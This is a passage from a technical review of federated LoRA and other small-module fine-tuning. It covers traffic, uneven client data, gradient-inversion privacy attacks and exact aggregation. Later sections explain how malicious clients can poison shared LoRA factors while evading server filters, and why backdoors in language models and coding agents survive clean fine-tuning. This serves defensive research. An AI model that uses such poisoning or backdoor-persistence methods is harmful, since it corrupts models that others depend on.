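Other ways of cutting traffic did worse than PEFT. When Sun, Khalid and colleagues trained every weight but selected one client per round instead of eight, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 91.7% to 74.8%. Each round still took 328 MB, compared with 5 to 7 MB for all eight clients using a PEFT module. A much smaller image network, trained in full, reached 49.8%, and training just the final classifier on top of the frozen ViT-B gave 72.5%.

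The choice of module also depended on the task. On PCam, a set of medical images very unlike the pre-training photographs, prompt vectors scored 86.5% and full fine-tuning 85.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On aerial and satellite images, full fine-tuning scored eight points higher.

Soft prompts keep the amount of data sent small only if clients send the prompt alone. Zhao, Du and colleagues also tried P-tuning, in which clients also sent the auxiliary network. Accuracy with BERT rose from 90.2% to 91.0%, but each client sent 25.4 million parameters instead of about 16,000.

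Cai and colleagues measured the total time and traffic needed to reach a chosen accuracy. They simulated 100 to 1,000 clients, 15 of them per round, on four language tasks. Their system starts with small adapters in the top layers of BERT. It splits each round's clients into three groups. One group trains the current adapters, another trains a deeper set, and the third trains a wider set. The system periodically compares the three and continues with the best. Reaching 99% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning took 0.2 to 4.5 hours instead of 31 to 124, with 127 times less traffic on average. On one task, total traffic fell from 2,194 GB to 9.9 GB.

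The gradual growth mattered because no fixed setting suited every task. The best fixed choice for reaching 99% on a news-classification task was adapters in only the top two layers, while labelling names in sentences needed them in all 12.

### When clients hold different kinds of data

Researchers usually create non-IID data by dividing each class among the clients in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the division is. At $\alpha = 10$ the clients have similar mixtures of classes, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ many clients have data from mostly one or two classes.

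Zhang and colleagues found little difference between $\alpha = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, every method lost accuracy, and the PEFT methods lost more than full fine-tuning. The researchers suggested that a model needs more trainable parameters when clients differ greatly.

The image experiments only partly support this. Sun, Khalid and colleagues compared IID and non-IID versions of CIFAR-100. With 16 clients, two per round, full fine-tuning scored 6.3 points lower on the non-IID version, adapters 9.4 and prompt vectors 6.1. The prompt vectors had fewer parameters than the adapters and still lost less, so the number of parameters cannot fully explain the losses. When all 16 clients took part in every round, each method lost less than two points. Much of the loss therefore came from using only a few unrepresentative clients in each round.

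Guo and colleagues reported a far larger advantage for small modules in a test where no two clients had a class in common. On Caltech101, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 29.9% with full fine-tuning, but only from 94.7% to 94.1% with the soft prompt. On a dataset of flowers, the prompt lost nearly 16 points but was still 50 points ahead of full fine-tuning.

Much of the improvement probably comes from CLIP itself, which can often match a picture to a class name without further training. Freezing CLIP preserves that ability, so a client with no panda pictures can still use the shared prompt with the word "panda". The fully fine-tuned baseline was an ordinary image classifier, which has to learn from examples which output stands for which class. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of using a small module from the benefit of starting with CLIP.

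The other two studies are less informative here. In *FedPrompt*, non-IID clients had different amounts of data, not deliberately different kinds. Cai and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 or 100, which makes the data close to IID.

### Recent benchmarks and the remaining traffic

Researchers now apply the method to much larger language models, often with medical data that hospitals cannot pool. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) compares federated training with training on pooled data and at a single institution, using tasks that include medical exam questions. Federated models often performed close to those trained on pooled data and tended to beat those trained at one institution. LoRA was generally the most reliable method when accuracy mattered more than saving computation. All the runs used PEFT, so the paper does not measure how much accuracy full fine-tuning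 would add.

*Flow of Knowledge* (2025) tested federated LoRA on a harder case of non-IID data, using medical datasets that differed even in language. Federated LoRA improved accuracy and made it more uniform across clients.

Even with LoRA, communication can limit training. According to *EcoLoRA* (2025), exchanging the modules over many rounds can take up most of the training time. *FedFit* (2026) raises the same concern about wireless devices. One response is to send only part of the module. In *FedLoVA*, Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos (2026) noticed that LoRA on the value matrices settled sooner than LoRA on the query matrices. Their clients train both but share only the value part. This cut communication by up to 7.8 times compared with other federated methods, with similar or better results.

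The download can also be much larger than the upload. In the FLoRA method, the server stacks the clients' modules and sends the whole stack to every client, so the download grows with the number of clients. *FLoRIST* (2025) compares download sizes for ten clients training TinyLlama, a language model with about one billion weights. The download in its method was 345 times smaller than in full fine-tuning and 60 times smaller than in FLoRA. FLoRA's download was therefore only about six times smaller than the full model.

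Parameter counts can hide such differences, so Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, measured the bytes sent in both directions. Of the five methods compared, the best compromise between traffic and quality was to train both LoRA factors at first and freeze one when progress slowed. This used 40.5% less traffic than FLoRA, with a very small increase in loss. The saving was smaller, 30%, on a model with three billion weights. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher.

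Clients can send small messages even when they train every weight in the model. *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models* (2023) presents a way to do this with less than 18 kilobytes of communication, which is less than a 20-vector soft prompt for Llama 2 7B. You therefore can't tell from the size of a client's message how much of the model that client can change, which is what matters for a backdoor.

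### Privacy

A server may be able to reconstruct training examples from the gradients it receives, so keeping data on the client does not guarantee privacy. Zhang and colleagues found that a standard attack of this kind recovered fewer words under PEFT than under full fine-tuning. But in *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Sami, Sen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed large batches of training images from adapter gradients alone, using a malicious server that had designed both the base model and the adapters for the purpose. *MineGrad* extends such attacks to LoRA, for both text and images.

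Sami and colleagues recommend stronger protection such as differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the result reveals little about any one example. Small modules have an advantage because they have fewer parameters to add noise to. In Sun, Khalid and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, noise reduced the accuracy of full fine-tuning from 92.1% to 77.6%. Adapters fell from 88.1% to 79.1% and prompt vectors from 89.9% to 78.4%, so both were slightly more accurate than full fine-tuning once noise was added.

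## How the server combines low-rank updates, and what it may fail to check

In LoRA, the change to a weight matrix is the product $BA$, but clients send $B$ and $A$ separately. The simplest server applies the FedAvg formula to each matrix. FedIT, an early system for federated instruction tuning, works this way, and later methods use it as their baseline. The product of the two averaged matrices generally differs from the average of the clients' products. A server that also checks $B$ and $A$ separately may miss a harmful change to the weights.

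### Why averaging the factors goes wrong

The problem is easiest to see when the matrices are single numbers. One client has $B = 1$ and $A = 1$, and another has $B = -1$ and $A = -1$. Both products $BA$ are 1, so the average change is 1. But the server averages $B$ and $A$ separately and gets 0 for each, so it applies a change of $0 \times 0 = 0$ even though both clients made the same change.

This can happen because many pairs of factors have the same product. Flipping both signs makes no difference to $BA$, and neither does doubling $B$ and halving $A$. If client $k$ has weight $p_k$ in the average, and bars mark averaged factors, the error is

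$$\sum_k p_k B_kA_k - \bar B\bar A = \sum_k p_k\,(B_k-\bar B)(A_k-\bar A)$$

The right-hand side is a kind of covariance. It is zero if all clients have the same $A$ or all have the same $B$, and it tends to grow as their factors become more different.

Real clients start each round from the same factors, so they are rarely as far apart as in the example. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, expect a larger error when clients train for longer between averages or hold different kinds of data. Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024), in *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, measured the error and confirmed the effect of longer training. They also found that the error was larger for query matrices than for value matrices and shrank over successive rounds. *CFLoRA* (2026) warns that small errors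 may still add up, since each round starts from the previous round's result.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *FLoRA*, explain the error by multiplying out the averages. For two clients with equal weight,

$$\bar B\bar A = \tfrac14\,(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)$$

The last two terms combine factors from different clients. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls such products "chimeric", because no client trained that combination. With ten clients, they make up 90 of the 100 terms. Wang and colleagues conclude that the noise from these terms outgrows the real update as the number of clients rises. That seems too strong, because if the clients' factors are nearly the same, a mixed product is nearly the same as an unmixed one, and the error is small however many mixed terms there are.

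### Three remedies and their costs

FFA-LoRA, proposed by Sun and colleagues, fixes $A$ at its random starting value $A_0$, and clients train and send only $B$. The average of the products $B_kA_0$ is then exactly $\bar B A_0$. Sun and colleagues were mainly concerned with differential privacy. If a client adds noise to both factors, the product contains noise multiplied by noise, and in one realistic setting they estimated that LoRA would have about three times as much noise as full fine-tuning. Fixing $A$ also avoids this multiplied noise.

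The drawback is that the module can respond only to the input directions that $A_0$ picks out, which are eight random directions out of 4,096 in the rank-8 example. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proves that if the best update needs other directions, the module cannot match it, however long it trains. One way around this, used in *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025), is for clients to train $B$ in one round and $A$ in the next. They always share the factor that isn't being trained, so the averaging stays exact.

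Wang and colleagues' method, FLoRA, doesn't average the factors at all. The server puts the clients' $B$ matrices side by side and their $A$ matrices on top of one another:

$$[B_1\;\;B_2]\begin{bmatrix}p_1A_1\\ p_2A_2\end{bmatrix} = p_1B_1A_1 + p_2B_2A_2$$

Stacking the clients' modules combines their updates exactly, even if the clients use different ranks. But ten rank-8 modules become one module of rank 80, which every client has to download. Clients then add the product to their base weights and start again with a fresh module. According to *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026), these restarts introduce substantial noise. Clients also receive one another's modules, which is a privacy risk, so Wang and colleagues split the modules into rank-1 pieces and shuffle them.

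FedEx-LoRA, from Singhal and colleagues, averages the factors as FedIT does. The server then computes the error from the formula above, called the residual, and clients add it to the base weights to correct the result. In the scalar example, the averaged factors give 0 and the residual is 1.

FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA therefore both change the "frozen" base between rounds. This probably matters for backdoors because part of a malicious client's update would end up in weights that later clients do not train.

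The next table shows how much each client downloads per round when there are ten clients. It uses the earlier example of Llama 2 7B with rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices, at two bytes per number.

| Method | What the server sends | Download |
|---|---|---|
| FedIT | Averaged $B$ and $A$ | 8.4 MB |
| FFA-LoRA | Averaged $B$ | 4.2 MB |
| FLoRA | Ten stacked pairs | 84 MB |
| FedEx-LoRA, compact residual | Averaged $B$ and $A$, plus two thin matrices | 92 MB |
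| FedEx-LoRA, full residual | Averaged $B$ and $A$, plus full-size matrices | 2.2 GB |

The two figures for FedEx-LoRA differ because the papers count its communication differently. *FedMomentum* (2026) counts a full-size residual and concludes that the method is no longer communication-efficient. Singhal and colleagues point out that the residual's rank is at most the number of clients times $r$, so the server can send it as two thin matrices. They report only a marginal increase in communication over FedIT, but they used three clients and five rounds, and the initial download of the base model made up most of their totals.

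Other methods keep the download as small as FedIT's but only approximate the true average. In *LoRA-FAIR* (2024), the server adjusts the averaged $B$ so that its product with the averaged $A$ comes closer to the true average. *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has the server reweight the clients' factors for the same purpose. Neither method can be exact in general, because the average of ten rank-8 changes can have rank 80, which no rank-8 pair can reproduce.

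### Does exact averaging improve accuracy?

The exact methods showed clear gains in their developers' own tests. Singhal and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with three clients and tested it on eight commonsense question sets. FedEx-LoRA averaged 86.0%, FedIT 83.6% and FFA-LoRA 77.4%, compared with 86.4% for LoRA on pooled data. FLoRA beat FedIT in all of Wang and colleagues' tests with equal ranks. The largest gap they found on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, was 30.8% to 16.4%. Guessing would score about 25%, so something besides the averaging error probably went wrong in that FedIT run.

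Later comparisons are less clear. *FLoRIST* reports MMLU scores for TinyLlama after 75 rounds of training on an instruction dataset. FFA-LoRA, which did worst in Singhal and colleagues' test, scored 31.6%, ahead of FLoRA at 29.0% and FedIT at 28.4%.

Franklin trained the same model on the same dataset with ten clients for 15 rounds. FedIT and FLoRA each took 2,578 MB of traffic in total and lowered held-out loss by 0.599, with no statistically detectable difference between them. FFA-LoRA took 983 MB and lowered it by 0.575. It saved more than half the traffic because $B$ is smaller than $A$ in TinyLlama's value matrices. Franklin's version of FLoRA compresses the stack back to the original rank, which avoids the large download but makes the averaging inexact. The data were also IID and each client made only one pass per round, conditions under which the averaging error should be smallest.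 A server with similar clients may gain nothing from exact averaging.

### What a server misses when it checks the factors separately

The same algebra causes a security problem. Suppose that honest clients send either $B = 1, A = 1$ or $B = -1, A = -1$, so their product $BA$ is always $1$. If another client sends $B = 1, A = -1$, its product is $-1$. A server that only compares $B$ with the other $B$s and $A$ with the other $A$s won't detect this, because honest clients also send each of those values.

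*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) describes a defence in which the server checks only $A$ for poisoning, then uses both $A$ and $B$ from the clients that pass. It checks $A$ because $A$ varied less than $B$ among honest clients with different data, and so gave a steadier signal.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, exploit this weakness with an attack they call gradient assembly poisoning. It applies to systems like FedIT, in which the server checks and averages the two factors separately. In the main experiments, two of the ten clients are malicious, and all ten take part in every round. Each attacker works alone. It knows how the system works and can choose the factors it sends, but it cannot see the server's internals or other clients' data. The attackers keep each factor within the range of honest ones and steer the shared module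 gradually over many rounds.

The researchers tested five language models on a public dataset of instructions. In the table below, BLEU measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so lower values mean more fluent answers. Each cell gives the value without the attack, then with it.

| Model | BLEU | Perplexity | Answers with malicious content |
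|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.80, 0.71 | 14.9, 30.4 | 1.4%, 6.6% |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.77, 0.83 | 21.6, 33.7 | 0.4%, 3.7% |
| LLaMA 33B | 0.81, 0.81 | 18.0, 38.0 | 3.1%, 5.1% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 0.76, 0.57 | 21.3, 70.1 | 0.3%, 5.6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.69, 0.66 | 5.9, 5.2 | 0%, 0.7% |

The share of malicious answers rose in every model, though never above 7%. The effect on quality was less consistent. ChatGLM got much worse, while GPT-2's perplexity improved slightly. For LLaMA 13B, the paper's text reports a fall in BLEU from 0.83 to 0.71, but its results table shows a rise from 0.77 to 0.83. One of the paper's headline figures, an 833% increase in errors, is a rise from 0.81% to 7.56% in LLaMA 7B's answers about geography and engineering.

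Three existing filters for malicious updates detected at most 1.2% of the attacks. The attack reached its target in 33 to 42 rounds, compared with 54 to 82 for attackers who could only poison their training data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also found that altering the update is far more effective than altering the data.

It is unclear whether this attack counts as a backdoor. Dong and colleagues design it to produce wrong outputs on chosen triggers and preserve ordinary performance, as a backdoor would. But their experiments measure overall answer quality and the share of bad answers by topic, not the attack success rate. The results are evidence that two clients in ten can damage a shared model and add some malicious content to its answers, but they don't establish that a trigger reliably produces a target output.

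### Whether low rank is to blame

An obvious defence is to check the product as well. Dong and colleagues suggest this but do not test it, and they warn that it would cost some of LoRA's efficiency. The cost should be small for many checks, because the server already has both factors and does not need to multiply them out. Similarity between two clients' changes, for example, is

$$\langle B_1A_1,\,B_2A_2\rangle = \operatorname{tr}\!\left((B_1^{\top}B_2)(A_2A_1^{\top})\right)$$

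where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. At rank 8, each bracket is only an 8 × 8 matrix. For matrices of width 4,096, this takes about half a million multiplications, while forming just one of the full products takes 134 million. The server can compute sizes and distances in the same way. If it uses secure aggregation, however, it never sees individual factors and cannot run either kind of check.

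Checking each client's product is not enough if the server then averages the factors separately. For example, if two clients send $B = 1, A = 1$ and a third sends $B = -1, A = -1$, all three products are 1 and pass the check. But both averaged factors are 1/3, so the server applies a change of 1/9 instead of 1. The server has to check the change it will apply, or combine the products exactly, as FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA do, which requires larger downloads.

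An attacker who knows about the product check can also limit the product. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) assumes malicious participants who keep the total deviation of their LoRA weights below a set bound. A product check would therefore remove the blind spot but would not stop every attack that stays close to honest behaviour. Full fine-tuning has the same limitation, even though the server sees each client's whole change directly.

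Fixing $A$ is a simpler way to remove the blind spot. Every client then has the same $A_0$, so $B$ alone determines the product. The rows of a large random $A_0$ are nearly at right angles and similar in length, so two clients' $B$ matrices are far apart roughly when their products are. Inspecting $B$ is therefore about as good as inspecting the product. Fixing $A$ also reduces traffic, but it lowers accuracy, as described above, by amounts that ranged from slight to severe. A malicious client can still send a harmful $B$, and Dong and colleagues did not test their attack against FFA-LoRA.

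Dong and colleagues' one argument about low rank itself is that LoRA confines updates to a few directions, so small malicious changes can build up along them over many rounds. Fixing $A$ would not help with this, since it makes the confinement permanent. But an attacker can also push steadily in one direction when every weight is trainable, and the experiments do not compare the two cases; the data-poisoning baseline attacks LoRA too. Dong and colleagues also state that a higher rank makes their attack more effective, because the attacker can match its target more closely. If that is right, the low rank limits the attacker, and the weakness they found comes from handling the two factors separately.

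## Why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Zhao and colleagues expect full fine-tuning on clean data to weaken a backdoor in the base model through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old behaviour as they learn something new. They argue that a small module changes too few parameters to do the same. The argument has three steps:

1. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so a model can fit them perfectly and keep its backdoor.
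2. Full fine-tuning may damage the backdoor anyway, because the trigger and the task share weights.
3. A small module changes the model less, or in fewer directions, and so does less damage.

The point about clean examples is true almost by definition. Whether full fine-tuning damages the backdoor, and whether training only a module damages it less, depends on the training run.

### A model with three weights

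The following model is an illustration, much simpler than any real network. It computes

$$\text{score} = v\,(w_c x_c + w_t x_t)$$

Here $x_c$ is the ordinary evidence in the input, such as how favourable a film review sounds, and $x_t$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants a negative score. The poisoned model has $v = 1$, $w_c = 1$ and $w_t = -10$, so a review with $x_c = 2$ scores 2 without the trigger and −8 with it.

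Suppose the correct score for the new task is $1.5\,x_c$. On clean examples $x_t = 0$, so $w_t$ has no effect on the score and gets no gradient. A module that can change only $w_c$ raises it to 1.5. Full fine-tuning might instead reach $v = 0.2$ and $w_c = 7.5$, which also gives $1.5\,x_c$. The two models agree on every clean input, but not on the review with the trigger:

$$\text{module: } 1 \times (1.5 \times 2 - 10) = -7 \qquad \text{full fine-tuning: } 0.2 \times (7.5 \times 2 - 10) = +1$$

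Training the module leaves the backdoor intact, while full fine-tuning removes it, even though $w_t$ is still −10 in both models. Full fine-tuning shrank $v$, which multiplies both the trigger and the ordinary evidence, and then raised $w_c$ to compensate on clean inputs.

Even then, the backdoor is only partly gone. A lukewarm review with $x_c = 1$ still scores −0.5 when the trigger is present, because its ordinary evidence is too weak to outweigh the trigger. A similar effect may explain why spam filtering was the hardest of the three tasks for Kurita and colleagues to attack. They suggested that spam emails contain so many obvious signs of spam that a trigger can't easily override them.

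### Clean data do not penalise the backdoor

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) compares ordinary fine-tuning with an ideal defense that would lower the loss on clean data and raise the backdoor loss, which is small when the trigger reliably produces the target. Ordinary fine-tuning only lowers the loss on clean data, because the defender has no examples with the trigger.

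Attackers can help a backdoor survive by choosing a rare trigger. Kurita and colleagues note that a rare word seldom appears in the fine-tuning data, so its embedding gets almost no gradient. They expected fine-tuning to overwrite a backdoor triggered by a common word such as "the".

But the backdoor also depends on weights that clean examples do change. For one small training step with learning rate $\eta$, Kurita and colleagues approximate the effect as

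$$\Delta L_{\text{backdoor}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{clean}}$$

Clean training weakens a backdoor when the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses point in opposing directions, because it then raises the backdoor loss. When the gradients point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) also concludes that aligned gradients can have this effect. *BadCLIP++* (2026) gives a theoretical bound under which clean fine-tuning does not reduce the attack success rate (ASR) if the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough.

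For a single weight matrix, the formula shows what "sharing weights" means. Suppose a clean input reaches the matrix as the vector $x$ and a triggered input reaches it as $t$. If $g$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss with respect to the matrix's output, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{clean}} = (g_b \cdot g)\,(t \cdot x)$$

If $t$ is at right angles to every clean $x$, plain gradient descent on clean data does not change how this matrix responds to $t$, even though every weight in it is trainable. For clean fine-tuning to damage the backdoor, it is therefore not enough that the trigger and the clean text share a matrix. They must also produce overlapping activations, or the damage must come from a later layer, as it did from $v$ in the illustration.

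The most recent test of these ideas used software-engineering agents, language models that edit and run code. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared poisoned models that differed either in the strength of the backdoor or in how well its gradient fitted the clean-training gradient. Greater strength and better fit were each associated with higher survival. Clean fine-tuning cut the ASR sharply in all three of their main models but did not eliminate it. Later reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for solving ordinary tasks, changed the ASR by at most one percentage point in the main test. This would be expected if neither kind of training penalises the backdoor and only fine-tuning happens to interfere with it.

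### Full fine-tuning can miss the backdoor

In the illustration, $v = 0.2$ and $w_c = 7.5$ is one possible result of full fine-tuning, but gradient descent with small steps would not reach it from the poisoned model. On clean data, it keeps $v^2 - w_c^2$ constant, so $v$ and $w_c$, which both start at 1, stay equal and rise to about 1.22. The next table compares the original poisoned model with several solutions that compute $1.5\,x_c$ on clean inputs.

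| Weights that training changed | $v$ | $w_c$ | Trigger's contribution, $v w_t$ | Score at $x_c = 2$ with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 1 | 1 | −10 | −8 |
| Only $w_c$ | 1 | 1.5 | −10 | −7 |
| Only $v$ | 1.5 | 1 | −15 | −12 |
| Both, the example above | 0.2 | 7.5 | −2 | +1 |
| Both, by small gradient steps | 1.22 | 1.22 | −12.2 | −9.2 |

Full fine-tuning with small steps strengthens the backdoor, and leaves it stronger than the module that changes only $w_c$ does. Which of these solutions training finds depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and the step size, since clean data cannot determine it.

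Kurita and colleagues' experiments show that when every weight is trainable, how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning can depend on the learning rate. One of their poisoned film-review models kept an ASR of 100% at a learning rate of 0.00002, but at 0.00005 the ASR fell to 65% and clean accuracy dropped from 92.3% to 90.1%. Other changes had little effect. The ASR was 99.7% with smaller batches and 100% with a different optimiser or slight weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step.

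One proposed defence is to fine-tune with a higher learning rate, just below the point where training breaks down, but this is unreliable. A poisoned classifier for toxic comments still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% when the higher rate was combined with smaller batches.

Wei and colleagues found that distance from the poisoned weights mattered too. They put four kinds of backdoor into an image classifier and fine-tuned it on all the clean data they had, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. Then they measured the clean and backdoor losses along a straight line from the poisoned weights to the fine-tuned ones, and beyond. Between the two, the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed low for three of the four attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning had stopped too early. A little further along the same line, the ASR dropped a great deal and accuracy hardly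 changed.

Their explanation assumes that the poisoned model is at a minimum of the backdoor loss. The gradient of that loss is then zero, so Kurita and colleagues' formula predicts no change, and the next term in the approximation takes over. If training changes the weights by $\Delta$,

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta + \Delta) - L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta) \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

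where $\theta$ stands for the poisoned weights and $H$ describes how sharply the backdoor loss curves in each direction. Moving twice as far does four times the damage, but a move in a flat direction does none. The assumption is only roughly right, because an attacker also trains the poisoned model to be accurate on clean data. Still, the formula explains why a small change to the weights might spare a backdoor, and why the size of the change is only part of the story.

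### Does a small module change the model less?

Most of the evidence concerns ordinary abilities rather than backdoors. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming or mathematics, then tested it on commonsense and science questions unrelated to the training. After training on programming instructions, the model scored 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA of rank 64. After training on mathematics, the difference almost disappeared at rank 256, with scores of 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for LoRA.

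Full fine-tuning also changed the weight matrices in many more directions than LoRA did. In continued training on code, its changes had 10 to 100 times the typical LoRA rank. This fits the claim that a small module disturbs less of the model.

But LoRA at low ranks also learns less than full fine-tuning, and a model that has learned less will usually have forgotten less. The comparison at rank 256 is fairer, because at that rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning on programming and still forgot less. On mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning gave a slightly better tradeoff between learning and forgetting.

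Shuttleworth and colleagues controlled for this difference in learning by comparing models with the same accuracy on the new task. LoRA still generally forgot less than full fine-tuning, but it forgot more at high learning rates. They also tested whether the strong new directions that LoRA adds to the weight matrices cause its forgetting. In one model, shrinking the strongest of these in each matrix undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. A change confined to a few directions can therefore cause a lot of forgetting.

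Studies that fine-tune a model on several tasks in sequence disagree about whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging the LoRA module into the weights after each one, LoRA lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. But *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 19.9% for full fine-tuning of BERT and 0.6% for LoRA. LoRA's final accuracy was lower, though, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so it had evidently learned less in the first place.

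Differences in learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tested a range of learning rates on GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. For every LoRA model on GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, as long as full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pre-training. They also reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result by considering only the learning rate that was best for the new task. At lower rates, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) likewise argues that forgetting depends on how training proceeds as well as on a model's capacity.

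LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and the size of the gap varies, which makes it hard to compare the methods fairly. In *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), full fine-tuning of a model to answer in German behaved like LoRA with a learning rate about eight times higher. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate was about 33 times that of full fine-tuning. If an experiment uses one rate for both, LoRA may leave a backdoor in place just because it has barely trained the model. A fair test would tune the learning rate for each method separately and compare models that do equally well on the new task.

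### Which parameters matter, as well as how many

A module's placement can matter more than its size. In the illustration, training only $w_c$ slightly weakens the backdoor, while training only $v$ strengthens it, even though each involves one parameter. A module that can change both can reach the solution that defeats the backdoor at $x_c = 2$ without changing $w_t$.

Real modules show a similar effect on ordinary forgetting. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which tenth of the entries in LoRA's $B$ matrices to train, each with 1,651,508 trainable parameters. Choosing the entries at random led to less forgetting than choosing those with the largest gradients, but the model also learned each task slightly less well.

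Zhao and colleagues found that backdoors survived less often under P-tuning v2 than under the original P-tuning, which they attribute to P-tuning v2 having more trainable parameters. But P-tuning v2 also puts its vectors at every layer, so either the number of parameters or their placement could explain the difference. The original P-tuning may not even have had fewer trainable parameters if its auxiliary network is counted.

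Low rank by itself offers the backdoor little protection at the very start of training. LoRA's first step changes only $B$, and for a single matrix the product of the two gradients becomes

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 (g_b \cdot g)\,(At \cdot Ax)$$

Because $A$ starts out random, $At \cdot Ax$ is on average proportional to $t \cdot x$, the overlap that matters in full fine-tuning. At this first step, LoRA therefore disturbs the backdoor about as much, relative to what it learns, as full fine-tuning of the same matrix would. If LoRA protects backdoors, the cause must be later steps, a smaller total change, or the many weights it leaves frozen, which often include the embeddings and feed-forward matrices.

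It is also unclear how far results about ordinary abilities apply to backdoors. A model uses the weights behind common sense to process almost any text, so training it on code or mathematics is likely to disturb them. A rare trigger may overlap much less with the new data, and an attacker can make its effect far stronger than the attack requires. A model could therefore forget a good deal of general knowledge and still keep its backdoor. Biderman and colleagues' findings make it plausible that small modules preserve backdoors, but confirming this requires measuring backdoors directly.

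### Missing capacity and missing signal

A module may fail to remove a backdoor for two reasons. It may lack the capacity, meaning that no setting of its parameters would both fit the task and cancel the trigger. Or it may have the capacity, but clean data provide no training signal towards such a setting.

The module that changes only $w_c$ cannot remove the backdoor, because the task requires $w_c = 1.5$ and the module has nothing else to adjust. A module that could also change $w_t$ could remove it, but training on clean data would leave $w_t$ at −10. A few triggered examples with correct labels would be enough to start changing $w_t$.

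LoRA has more capacity than its low rank suggests. If $t$ is a vector of length one in the trigger's direction, a change of rank one makes a matrix ignore it:

$$\left(W - (Wt)\,t^{\top}\right)t = Wt - Wt = 0$$

Inputs at right angles to $t$ pass through the matrix as before. In a real network, a trigger probably affects several directions in several layers, but LoRA can usually change several directions in each of many matrices. The missing signal is therefore probably a bigger problem for LoRA than a lack of capacity. A soft prompt cannot edit any matrix and can affect the backdoor only through attention, so a lack of capacity is a more serious possibility for soft prompts.

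Some defences make up for the missing signal without knowing the trigger. Wei and colleagues' method pushes the model away from its poisoned weights while keeping its clean loss low. They measure that distance on only part of the model, such as the final layers, to avoid overfitting a small clean dataset. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) proposes retraining one layer on clean data, with a different optimisation method and a penalty that protects clean accuracy. If a single layer can be enough, having few trainable parameters does not in itself prevent the backdoor from being removed.

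Weight decay shrinks even weights that get no gradient, but at ordinary settings it does so too little to remove a backdoor. With a learning rate of 0.00002, a decay setting of 0.01 and 6,000 steps, the standard form of weight decay shrinks such a weight by about 0.1%. In LoRA, weight decay works against removing the backdoor, because it shrinks $B$ and $A$ and so pulls the model back towards the poisoned base.

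Raising LoRA's rank adds capacity but no training signal to remove the backdoor, so it may not help much. Longer training does not add that signal either, but it gives accidental damage to the backdoor more time to build up. When Zhan and colleagues kept training one model on the same clean data, the ASR fell further but the backdoor did not disappear. In a federated system, the accumulated change also depends on the number of rounds and on how much the clients' updates cancel out when the server averages them.

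## How often backdoors survive clean fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues tested their argument by fine-tuning poisoned language models on clean data in five ways and measuring how often the backdoor still worked. On film-review sentiment, when the attacker did not have the user's dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 43% after full fine-tuning and 90% after LoRA. But the difference almost vanished on another of their datasets, where the backdoor usually survived full fine-tuning too.

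### How the experiment worked

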